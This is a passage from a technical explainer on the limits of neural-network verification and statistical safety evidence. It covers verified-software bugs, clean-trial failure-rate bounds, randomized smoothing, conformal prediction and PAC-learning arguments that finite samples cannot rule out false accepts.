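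Claiming that the expected *number* of violations is 0 would be much stronger. A count cannot be negative, so its average is 0 only if violations have probability zero.

### Three percentages

A verifier has "100% soundness" if every certificate it issues is true. A list of questions is "100% verified" if the verifier returned "holds" for all of them. A network's "certified accuracy" on a test set is the share of inputs whose surroundings the verifier certified.

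The percentage of properties a verifier judges correctly can be much higher than the percentage it certifies. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN gave the correct answer for every aircraft property but certified only 75% of them, because the rest were false.

Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, ran the same verifier on randomly chosen images of handwritten digits to check whether a network with 512 neurons would keep its answer if every pixel could change by up to 0.03. Of 993 checks, the verifier certified 294 (30%), found violations in 695 and ran out of time on 4.

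Each of the 294 certificates is a proof about infinitely many images, but the 30% is an estimate, because the verifier checked only a random sample of images. Another random sample of the same size would typically give a share within about three percentage points of this one. The estimate applies only to images from the same source. Certifying the surroundings of a new image requires running the verifier again.

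Timeouts add more uncertainty. For a larger network with six layers, the verifier certified 402 of 840 images, found violations for 313 and timed out on the other 125. The share of the sample that is robust could therefore be anywhere from 48% to 63%. Certified accuracy is the lower figure, so a better verifier can raise it without any change to the network.

### When the specification differs from the intention

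Some of the 695 violations were arguably not mistakes. In one case, the permitted changes had turned a picture of a 0 into one that could equally be a 6, and the network classified it as a 6. This counts as a violation of local robustness because the answer changed, but a person might accept either answer.

To estimate how often this happens, Afzal and colleagues had nine other classifiers label each altered image and accepted any label that at least three of them gave. By that test, 48 of the 695 violations (7%) were acceptable answers. The researchers then checked the images by eye, rejecting 13 of the 48 and finding 44 more acceptable answers among the rest, for a total of 79 (11%). (The paper prints 12.86%, which does not match its own counts.) For a network that classifies small colour photographs, the classifiers' vote accepted 12 of 615 violations, and the check by eye brought the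 total to 35 (6%). These figures depend on the researchers' judgement of blurry images and on one network of each kind, but they show that the problem is not confined to a few odd cases.

The researchers also tried a looser specification, which let the network give any label that the other classifiers had given to the original image. With the same network and images, the number of certified digits rose from 294 to 307.

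A strict specification can also produce an undesirable certificate. If a verifier proved that the network answers "0" throughout the neighbourhood of that first picture, the certificate would be true, but it would not be evidence of good behaviour, because the neighbourhood includes an image that looks like a 6.

Several people work on an industrial requirement before a verifier checks it. Fink, Adiego and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, describe the steps that new standards recommend for control systems: a safety engineer states a requirement from a risk analysis, a control engineer turns it into concrete limits, and an expert in formal methods writes the formula. The three have different training and vocabularies, so they often misunderstand each other and have to repeat the process several times.

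The tools also limit the choice of formula. Checking a large region is hard, so most verifiers accept only a small neighbourhood of one input, and often only linear conditions on the output. An engineer may therefore have to rephrase the requirement or prove something narrower. At CERN, engineers wanted to know whether a network that controls a cooling tower could ever produce fan speeds in a certain range. Verifiers prove statements about all inputs, so the formal question was whether every output lies outside that range. A result of "holds" is undesirable here because it means the fan can never run at those speeds.

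### Networks in a feedback loop

A controller's output changes the system it controls, which changes the controller's next input. A proof about the network alone covers one pass from input to output, so it cannot by itself rule out unsafe behavior that builds up over many passes.

Suppose a network controls a heater, and the temperature must never go above 60 °C. A verifier proves that the network never raises the temperature by more than 1 degree per step. The temperature starts at 30 °C, and the network raises it by 0.5 degrees at every step. The certificate is true at each step, but the temperature reaches 60.5 °C at step 61.

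*Time-bounded* verification follows the loop for a fixed number of steps. At each step, it computes a set that contains every state the system can reach. For the heater, a proof over 50 steps would succeed, because the temperature is then only 55 °C. Teuber and colleagues note that such guarantees typically cover seconds, not minutes or hours, whereas a car's cruise control has to be safe for the whole trip, however long it is. Covering more steps takes more computation, and errors from over-approximation can build up until the proof fails.

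A proof over unlimited time usually relies on an *invariant*, a set of states that the system can never leave. It has three parts:

1. The system starts in the set.
2. From any state in the set, the controller's action leads to another state in the set.
3. Every state in the set is safe.

The system is then safe after one step and, by the same argument, after every later step. For the heater, the set can be all temperatures T up to 60 °C. The controller only has to raise the temperature by no more than 60 − T for every such T. This is a property of the network alone, so an ordinary verifier can check it. The faulty network fails at T = 60, where the permitted rise is 0 and the actual rise is 0.5. A network that raises the temperature by the smaller of 0.5 and (60 − T)/2 passes, so the loop stays safe forever.

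Finding a suitable invariant for a realistic system is difficult. One approach is to train a second function, called a barrier function, whose values define the invariant set, and then verify it. Fink and colleagues describe constructing valid barrier functions for large networks as an open research problem. Teuber and colleagues instead reuse existing proofs from control theory. They start with a *control envelope*, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state. For the car that follows another, the envelope always permits full braking and permits acceleration only when enough distance remains. Once the envelope has been proved safe for unlimited time, including the continuous motion between decisions, their method derives a formula that requires the network to choose a permitted action in every state of the invariant. Their soundness theorem extends the envelope's unlimited-time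 guarantee to the control loop containing the network if a sound verifier proves this formula.

They applied the method to the networks that advise pilots to climb or descend, which have 270 ReLUs. The networks' advice depends on the advice the pilot is already following, so there were eight previous advisories to check. For intruders in level flight, the tool proved the networks safe for two previous advisories, "do not climb" and "do not descend", in less than half an hour each. For each of the other six, it found thousands of regions of unsafe inputs. In one case, the pilot was already climbing and the network advised descending, which led to a near collision six seconds later.

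The method also found a flaw that tests had missed. The researchers had trained a network to steer an airship in changing winds. It performed very well on average, but the analysis proved it unsafe in large parts of the input space, because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail.

### Where verified software failed

Developers of ordinary software have used machine-checked proofs for longer, and two studies searched systematically for bugs in the results.

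Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of the same data on several computers. The proofs covered the protocols, the rules by which the computers stay in agreement. The researchers found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
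| Code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, so a duplicated message could overwrite newer data |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool could report any program as verified |

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs and found none in the verified protocols. In four widely used systems without verified protocols, users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs within a single year. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems are much larger and do far more. Even so, finding no protocol bugs is good evidence that the proofs worked, since protocols of this kind are notoriously hard to implement correctly.

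The specification bug in IronFleet resembles the problem with digits, but in the more dangerous direction. The software discarded duplicate requests, but when the researchers changed seven lines to disable this feature, the program still passed verification. The developers replied that their definition of correctness had never included the feature, so the two groups disagreed about whether this was a bug.

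The build tool's bug was more basic. The tool checked only for the verifier's message that it had found no errors, so it missed a second message that the prover had crashed. Mismatched libraries in IronFleet's distribution caused such a crash, and even a program that asserted a falsehood would then pass.

One of Verdi's bugs appeared in code generated from the proved part. If one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function ran out of memory and the server crashed. The proof covered the function's result but not the memory it needed.

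Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, reached a similar result for compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs.

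One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved most of the translation correct. Csmith found six bugs in CompCert's unproved front end, which processes the source code first, and each made the compiler silently produce wrong code. Two more bugs arose because the description of the target processor omitted the maximum size of a number in one instruction. The proof was valid only for a processor without that limit.

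Csmith, which tests compilers on randomly generated programs, found no wrong translations in the middle section of CompCert, where programs are rewritten to run faster, after about six years of processor time. Random tests cannot prove that this section has no bugs, but the same tests readily found bugs in the middle section of every other compiler tested. In GCC, one of the most widely used compilers, 49 of the 79 bugs Csmith found were in that section.

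The bugs in both studies led to work on the parts that the proofs did not cover. CompCert's main developer extended the proof to some of the front-end steps that had gone wrong. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests that checks only the specification, the tools and the connecting code, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs in their study.

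## How much safety can sampling establish?

Engineers usually test the parts of a system that a proof does not cover, and for many systems a test record is the only evidence of safety. When every test passes, they can calculate an upper limit on how often violations occur. More tests lower this limit, but no number of tests brings it to zero.

### What a clean record shows

Let v be the *violation rate*, the probability that a case drawn at random from some fixed distribution is a violation. One trial is clean with probability 1 − v, so n independent trials are all clean with probability (1 − v)^n. Now choose a small number α, such as 0.05, and find the rate at which a clean record has exactly that probability:

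(1 − v)^n = α, so v = 1 − α^(1/n).

If none of n independent samples violates the property, then with confidence 1 − α the violation rate is at most 1 − α^(1/n). At any higher rate, the probability of seeing no violations would be below α. At 95% confidence the limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean trials | Highest violation rate at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
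|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 8.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.05% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.0005% |

When α is below 1, α^(1/n) is also below 1 for every finite n, so the limit stays above zero. The limit is zero only if α = 1, which means a confidence of 0%.

A confidence of 95% means that a system with a violation rate above the limit would pass all the tests less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a system that passes has a rate below the limit. Suppose a workshop produces only systems with a violation rate of 10%. About one in 200 of them will pass 50 tests, and the limit of 5.8% will be wrong for every one that does.

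The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and come from the distribution the system will meet in use, that nobody changes the system, and that the testers fixed the number of trials in advance. If one violation occurs, the 95% confidence limit rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

Testers must also be able to recognise a violation. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss a monitor that can overrule a self-driving car and make it brake. If the car brakes and nothing happens, the record does not show whether braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if it had not braked. Some logs record only that the monitor failed, not whether it braked needlessly or missed a danger. Salako and Muhammad found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic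 conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

### Targets too low to test

For some systems, even the last row of the table is far too weak. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that this is reasonable, because it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

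In the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test such a system in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They assumed a failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour flight, which means an average of 10^10 hours between failures. A single unit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 units running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than assumed would take about three times as long, without any failures.

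Repairing the program between tests does not shorten the wait enough. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait for a failure drops to 1.3 years. They did not think this helped with flight control, which handles ten or more inputs a second.

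Small neural networks change that part of the argument, because they can run much faster than real time. At ten inputs a second, the aircraft target allows a failure probability of 2.8 × 10^-15 per input, so showing that a network meets it would take about 10^15 inputs without a failure. A cluster of processors evaluating a billion inputs a second could test that many in less than two weeks. But the inputs would have to come from a simulator that matched real flight almost perfectly. If the simulator left out situations that make up one part in 10^14 of real inputs, failures in those situations alone could exceed the target.

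Cars have a less demanding target, but it is still hard to reach through road testing. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) applied the same formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

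That is the best case. If the cars caused deaths at the human rate, estimating the rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Less serious events require fewer miles. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough evidence that the cars match the human injury rate.

### Can earlier evidence shorten the test?

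An engineer usually knows something about a system before testing it. *Bayesian* statistics can take this knowledge into account. It starts with a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, called the *prior*, and updates it with the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini used this approach and found that it gives little help to someone who starts from ignorance. If a program has run for t0 hours without a failure, the probability that it runs for another t hours without one is

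t0 / (t0 + t).

A program with 1,000 clean hours therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To get an even chance of 10^9 hours, the testers must first observe 10^9 clean hours, or more than 100,000 years. A strong prior shortens the test, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. In one of their examples, testers who want an even chance of 10^6 clean hours but are willing to test for only 10^3 essentially have to believe the claim before they begin.

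Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, replied to the RAND report with a method that needs only part of a prior. The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal ε. The method then considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable result. For a clean record of n miles, the odds that the rate is at most p, where p is above ε, come to

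θ/(1 − θ) × ((1 − ε)/(1 − p))^n.

Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver, and wants to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as one. The odds start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1, so the test only has to roughly double them. That takes 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. If the assessor starts out 10% confident, the odds start at 1 to 9 and have to grow 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles.

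This saving depends on the assessor having good evidence for the initial 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come partly from formal verification of a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop, so that proof and testing support each other. Under their method, no number of clean miles can support a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor has not stated how far below ε the rate might be.

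### A violation that 10,000 samples miss

The small network from earlier sections computes y = 1.5 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which is at least 0.5 for every x from −1 to 1. Three more neurons can add a narrow dip at x = 0.3:

y_new = y − 1,200,000 × [max(0, x − 0.299998) − 2 max(0, x − 0.3) + max(0, x − 0.300002)].

The bracket is 0 everywhere except between 0.299998 and 0.300002. At x = 0.3 the added term lowers the score by 2.4, from 1.2 to −1.2. The violations lie between about 0.299999 and 0.300001. That interval has width 0.000002 in an input range of length 2, so it contains one millionth of the inputs.

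If the true violation rate is 0.0001%, the chance that 10,000 uniform random samples all miss the violations is 0.999999^10,000, or 99.0%. It takes about three million samples to have a 95% chance of finding one. The clean-trial limit is still correct, because after 10,000 clean trials it is 0.03%, well above the true rate.

Someone who can read the weights can find the lowest score with only six tests. The score is piecewise linear, so it reaches its minimum at an end of the range or where a neuron switches on or off. The ends are −1 and 1, and neurons switch at 0, 0.299998, 0.3 and 0.300002. The test at 0.3 finds the violation.

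This dip is artificial, though researchers plant similar violations to test verifiers. Real systems also contain rare faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. *Formal Verification of DNN for Safety of Robotics Operation* (Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli, 2024) describes a robot that had learned to navigate to a target using laser distance readings. It usually succeeded in tests, but a verifier found readings that trapped it in an endless loop of alternating moves.

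With many inputs, a set of violations can be wide in every direction and still have a tiny volume. Suppose a network has 784 inputs, as for a small picture of a digit, and the violations fill a box that spans 97% of each input's range. The box occupies 0.97^784 of the input region, or about 4 parts in 100 billion. A billion uniform samples would probably all miss it.

### When a low rate is not enough

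A failure rate of one in a million may be acceptable if the inputs come from the tested distribution. But an adversary chooses inputs deliberately, and one who knows a gate's weakness can make it fail every time, even if its false-accept rate is low.

An optimiser can have the same effect without any hostile intent. Suppose a planning program generates three million candidate actions, scores them and carries out the one with the highest score. If one action in a million is unsafe, there is a 95% chance that the list contains at least one unsafe action. If unsafe actions also tend to score highest, perhaps because skipping precautions saves time, the planner will usually choose one. This can happen even when random testing has correctly estimated that only one candidate in a million is unsafe.

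The distribution of inputs can also change after testing. If no set of inputs becomes more than M times as likely as it was in the tests, the violation rate cannot grow by more than a factor of M. With an M of 100, an upper limit of 0.03% on the violation rate rises to 3%. Often no such M exists. In the network with the dip, for example, a faulty sensor that always reports 0.3 raises the violation rate from one in a million to 100%.

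Zhao and colleagues calculated how much extra testing is needed when an assessor has modest doubts about such a change. In their example, a car has driven 69 million clean miles in one city, enough for the claim above, and now moves to another. If the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs another 19 million clean miles. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the original test. Further testing in the old setting may also stop helping. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), the car had 200 clean trials in the new setting. Adding 1,000 clean trials from the old setting raised the assessor's confidence from 0.844 to about 0.899, where it levelled off.

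Tuning a system on its tests also invalidates the calculation. Suppose a team trains 100 networks, each with a violation rate of 5.8%, and runs 50 tests on each. Each network has a 5% chance of passing all its tests, so the chance that at least one network does is 99.4%. If the team picks that network, its clean record is accurate but almost worthless as evidence. One correction is to divide α by the number of candidates, which raises the limit for 50 clean tests from 5.8% to 14%. Another is to test the chosen network again on fresh cases.

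Once a team has used a failed test to fix a system, passing that test again shows little about other inputs. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the possible harm from a bad repair has no upper limit. They saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired program for a long time without failure.

### Randomized smoothing

Some certificates are statistical by design. The best known come from *randomized smoothing*, which changes the classifier so that sampling can establish a property of every input in a neighbourhood. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves the standard theorem.

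Let f be any classifier. The smoothed classifier g takes an input x, adds random noise to every number in it, and returns the class that f is most likely to give to the noisy result. The noise follows the normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose f gives class A to the noisy input with a probability of at least p, and p is above one half. Then g returns A for every input whose distance from x is less than

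R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so a share p of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. For p = 0.977, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2, so noise with σ = 0.5 gives a radius of about 1.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues considered every classifier f that gives class A to at least a share p of the noisy inputs around x, and found the one whose share falls lowest when x moves by a distance d. This worst case has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Its share for class A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), so every f that meets the condition keeps at least that share, which is above one half exactly when d is less than σ Φ⁻¹(p).

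Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it. It classifies 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the leading class, then 100,000 fresh copies to calculate a lower limit on p at 99.9% confidence. If the limit is above one half, the method returns the class and the radius; otherwise it abstains.

With a probability of at least 99.9%, the method either abstains or returns a class and radius that are correct for g. This probability is only over the noise that the method draws, so it does not depend on how images are distributed. The guarantee covers every input within the radius, including one that an adversary chooses. Sampling is sufficient here because it estimates only one number at one point, and the theorem extends the result to the neighbourhood, much as a Lipschitz constant does for a measured margin.

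The limit on what failure-free trials can establish also applies to this method. If all 100,000 copies receive the same class, the lower limit on p is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. The radius therefore cannot exceed about 3.8σ, even if f gives that class to every possible input.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to f. Let f label an input "safe" when the score of the network with the dip is above 0. If σ is 0.01, noise around x = 0.3 lands among the violations less than once in 10,000 draws, so g returns "safe" there and the method can certify it. The certificate is correct for g, but f still labels 0.3 as unsafe. Anyone who relies on the certificate must therefore deploy g and sample again for every prediction. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 categories, g abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples each and on 1% with 10,000.

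The method can also produce a false certificate, so it is not sound in the strict sense. An error probability of 0.1% allows an average of up to 1,000 false certificates in a million. However, when all the copies agree, reducing the error probability from one in a thousand to one in a billion takes only three times as many samples for the same radius.

Smoothing became popular because it works with networks of any size and design. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of a sample of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5, 37% at a radius of 1 and 12% at a radius of 3. A radius of 1 is enough to change 1,000 pixels by 8 shades each, out of 255. Each certificate took 110 seconds.

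*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher figures on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. When distance is the sum of the absolute changes, its certified accuracy is 86.1% at a radius of 0.5 and 81.0% at a radius of 3, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier results in its comparison. It also makes certification almost ten times faster. But the method calculates the effect of noise with a simplified, locally linear model of the network. Unless it also bounds the error of that simplification, its certificates are weaker than those of Cohen and colleagues, and the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable.

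Certificates without any sampling error have improved too. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes networks whose Lipschitz constant is 1 by design, so the margin gives the certified radius directly. The largest, with two billion parameters, certified 22.4% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network of this type. Smoothing had already reached 37% in 2019, so accepting a small probability of error has allowed researchers to certify more large images.

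### Conformal methods

*Conformal prediction* uses past scores to set a limit for the next one. Suppose a tester has n safety scores and is about to draw one more from the same distribution. All orderings of the n + 1 scores are equally likely, so the new score has a chance of at most 1/(n + 1) of being lower than all the others. More generally, if the limit is the k-th lowest past score, then

P(the new score falls below the limit) ≤ k/(n + 1).

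If the limit is set at the tenth lowest of 999 past scores, the probability that a new case scores below it is at most 1%. The proof uses no facts about the network, so the method works for networks of any size, but it requires the new case to come from the same distribution as the past ones.

The probability is an average over possible sets of past scores as well as new scores, so for a particular set, the chance that a new score falls below the limit can be higher. If a tester uses the lowest of 999 scores as the limit, the average chance is 0.1%, but for one set in 20 the true chance is above 0.3%. This 0.3% is also the upper bound on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, after 999 trials without a failure.

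In the 2025 verification competition, the tool NNV also had a conformal mode, which according to Kaulen and colleagues works better on larger networks and inputs but offers only probabilistic guarantees. For the network with the dip, the lowest of 10,000 random scores would most likely be about 0.5, and a conformal limit of 0.5 would be valid as a statement about the next random input. But a sound verifier could not issue a "holds" verdict for the same network.

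### Probabilistic verification

Some researchers think a probability is the right thing to verify. In *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling* (2019), Mangal, Nori and Orso argued that training is a random process, so a trained network is very unlikely to be correct on every input. They suggested that it may be reasonable to call a network robust if it fails only on inputs that hardly ever occur. This standard is sensible when inputs arise naturally and their distribution is well known, but poor when an adversary or an optimiser supplies them.

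Probabilistic verification aims to find what share of a region consists of violations. Marzari and colleagues describe an exact method based on branch and bound. The verifier keeps splitting the region until each part is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, then adds up the volumes of the unsafe parts. The result involves no randomness, but it measures volume, which may differ greatly from how often the inputs occur in use. The method also takes far more computation than ordinary verification, because it has to settle every part, while an ordinary verifier can stop at the first violation. The counting problem is #P-complete, and so at least as hard as any problem in NP, and the basic method can fail on networks with only five inputs.

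The approximate method CountingProVe reduces the work. At each split, it uses samples to divide the violations as evenly as it can between two halves, then keeps only one. After s splits, it counts the violations in the remaining part exactly and multiplies by 2^s. Its guarantee about the total holds with a stated probability over the method's own random choices. Simpler methods sample the region and estimate the rate. They are orders of magnitude faster, but in experiments by Marzari and colleagues they could miss very low violation rates altogether.

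Mangal and colleagues proposed combining sound verification with sampling. Suppose a sound verifier proves that 99.9% of a region is safe and runs out of time on the rest. If 10,000 random samples from the unresolved part contain no violations, the violation rate there is at most 0.03% at 95% confidence. The rate in the whole region is then at most 0.00003%, which is 1,000 times lower than 10,000 clean samples from the whole region could establish without the proof.

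The combination is also much better at finding violations. In the network with the dip, suppose the verifier resolves everything except a region around 0.3 that makes up a thousandth of the range. If violations fill a thousandth of that region, 10,000 samples from it have a more than 99.99% chance of including at least one. The same number of samples spread over the whole range would have only a 1% chance.

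## Why can a classifier trained on finite samples not guarantee zero false accepts?

Samples can be used to build a gate as well as to estimate how often a finished system fails. Engineers train a classifier on cases they know to be safe or unsafe, then use it to accept or reject unlabelled cases. The gate can be very accurate, but a finite set of labels can never prove that it makes no false accepts unless we also assume something about where the unsafe cases lie.

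### Two worlds with the same labels

The argument takes four steps:

1. Take any finite set of labelled cases and any learning algorithm. Suppose the resulting gate accepts a case x outside that set.
2. Imagine two worlds in which all the labelled cases have the same labels, but x is safe in one world and unsafe in the other.
3. The algorithm receives the same data in both worlds, so it produces the same gate, which accepts x in both.
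4. In the world where x is unsafe, this is a false accept.

The training labels are equally consistent with an unsampled case x being safe or unsafe. A classifier guaranteed to make no false accepts must therefore reject every case outside its sample, so it can accept only cases already known to be safe. Randomizing the algorithm does not help, because the chance of accepting x is the same whether x is safe or unsafe.

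The small network from earlier sections and its version with a narrow dip at x = 0.3 are two such worlds. Their scores differ only within the dip, and there is a 98% chance that none of 10,000 random samples lands there. In that case, every sample has the same score in both networks, so no method that relies on the samples alone can tell the networks apart. A sound verifier can distinguish them because it also uses the network's weights.

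*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) completes the argument by choosing a probability distribution for the bad world. Each of the m labelled cases has probability (1 − ε)/m, and x has the remaining probability ε. The original sample can then occur in the bad world too, and when it does, the gate errs on the next case with probability ε. If all the labelled cases were safe, x is the only unsafe case that can occur, so the false-accept rate δ is 1, however small ε is.

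### How much error is unavoidable?

This shows that a false accept is possible, but the sample that leads to it may be very unlikely. The *no-free-lunch theorem* shows that large errors can also be likely. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) proves the theorem for any algorithm that learns from m labelled cases when there are more than 2m possible cases. For every such algorithm, there is a distribution of labelled cases that some rule classifies perfectly, but on which the algorithm has at least a 1 in 7 chance of producing a classifier that is wrong at least an eighth of the time.

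The proof considers 2m equally likely cases and every possible way to label them. A sample of m cases leaves at least half of the 2m unseen. For any unseen case, the labelings form pairs that differ only in that case's label, and the classifier is right under one labeling in each pair and wrong under the other. Averaged over all labelings, it is therefore wrong on half of the unseen cases, or at least a quarter of all cases. Some labeling must be at least as bad as the average, so its expected error is at least 1/4. Under that labeling, the chance of an error rate of 1/8 or more must be at least 1/7, because otherwise the expected error would be less than 1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 1/8 = 1/4. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) gives the proof in a form that a computer can check.

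The error in the theorem includes wrong rejections as well as wrong acceptances, so a gate can still avoid false accepts by rejecting every unseen case. If it accepts a share *a* of the unseen cases, then over all the worlds together it accepts a share *a* of the unseen safe cases and the same share of the unseen unsafe ones, which is no better on average than accepting cases at random.

Learning works in practice because real labels are not picked at random from all possible labellings. For instance, similar cases usually have similar labels. Theorists express such knowledge as a *hypothesis class*, a set of rules assumed to contain the true one.

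### Probably approximately correct learning

Valiant introduced the standard theory of learning from random examples in 1984. It assumes that the true rule belongs to a known class and that the learner receives m independent random cases with correct labels. An algorithm is a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learner for the class if, for every distribution of cases and every true rule in the class,

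P(the classifier's error rate is at most ε) ≥ 1 − δ′.

Here ε is the permitted error rate and δ′ is the permitted chance of failure. *Understanding Machine Learning* explains that the definition needs both because a random sample may happen to contain the same case repeatedly, and even a representative sample is finite and can miss fine details.

The error rate counts both false accepts and false rejects, so a low ε does not guarantee a low false-accept rate. If 1% of cases are unsafe, a gate with an error rate of 0.1% could accept one in ten unsafe cases. A gate that accepts everything would have an error rate of only 1%.

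The number of samples needed depends on how flexible the class is. A class *shatters* a set of cases if it contains a rule for every possible way of labelling them. When a class shatters a set, the labels of some cases give no information about the labels of the others, so the argument from pairs of worlds applies even though the class is known. The *Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

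For the class of rules "safe below a certain temperature", the VC dimension d is 1. Such a rule can give either label to a single temperature, but it can't label the lower of two temperatures unsafe and the higher one safe. For rectangles with horizontal and vertical sides, d is 4. If four points lie at the top, bottom, left and right of a circle, a rectangle can enclose any subset of them and exclude the rest. No set of five points allows this, because a rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest points also contains every other point in the set.

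The VC dimension often equals the number of adjustable parameters, but one class of sine waves has a single parameter and an infinite VC dimension. In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved that a finite VC dimension is the essential condition for learning under an arbitrary distribution.

Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, combines two older results into a lower bound. For ε up to 1/8 and δ′ up to 1/100, every PAC learner needs at least

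max( (d − 1)/(32ε), ((1 − ε)/ε) × ln(1/δ′) )

samples. Apart from constant factors, this is (d + log(1/δ′))/ε. Hanneke also found an algorithm that needs no more than a constant multiple of this number, which settled a question that had been open for decades. With δ′ = 0.01, the lower bound gives:

| Permitted error rate ε | Samples needed when d = 4 | Samples needed when d = 1,000,001 |
|---|---|---|
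| 1% | 456 | 3.1 million |
| 0.1% | 4,601 | 31 million |
| 0.0001% | 4.6 million | 31 billion |

An error rate of zero would require infinitely many samples. A learner that achieved ε = 0 with a finite number of samples would also meet the definition for every positive ε with the same number, but the lower bound on the number of samples exceeds any finite number once ε is small enough. The theorem excludes classes with only one or two rules. If a class has two rules that disagree on every case, a single label identifies the true one.

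The proof of the d/ε term again relies on labels the learner has not seen. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) uses a shattered set with one common case, which has probability 1 − 4ε, and d rare cases, which share the remaining 4ε equally. To keep its error rate at or below ε, a learner must label at least three quarters of the rare cases correctly. It can only guess the labels of those it has not seen, and half of its guesses will be wrong on average, so it has to see about half of the rare cases. Only a fraction 4ε of the samples are rare cases, so this takes at least about d/(8ε) samples. The log(1/δ′)/ε term comes from the chance that the samples include none of the cases on which two rules differ, which is calculated in the same way as for a test record without failures.

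These bounds are for the worst-case distribution, so a real task may need far fewer samples. But a real task may also be harder than the theory assumes, because some labels may be wrong or the true rule may lie outside the class. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026), the number of samples then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Here ε is the excess error over the best rule in the class, not the total error rate.

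### Why the usual improvements don't reach zero

Getting every training label right does not prove that a classifier will make no false accepts. A table that stores the training cases also scores 100%, as does any other rule that matches the training labels, whatever it does on other inputs. In a class of N rules, the chance that some rule with an error rate above ε fits all m labels is at most N(1 − ε)^m. With 1,000 rules, 1,000 samples and ε = 1%, this bound is about 4%. More samples make it smaller, but never zero.

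More data lowers the error rate ε that a learner can guarantee, and under the best known bounds, doubling the sample roughly halves it. But the gate still accepts cases that nobody has labelled, so a false accept remains possible.

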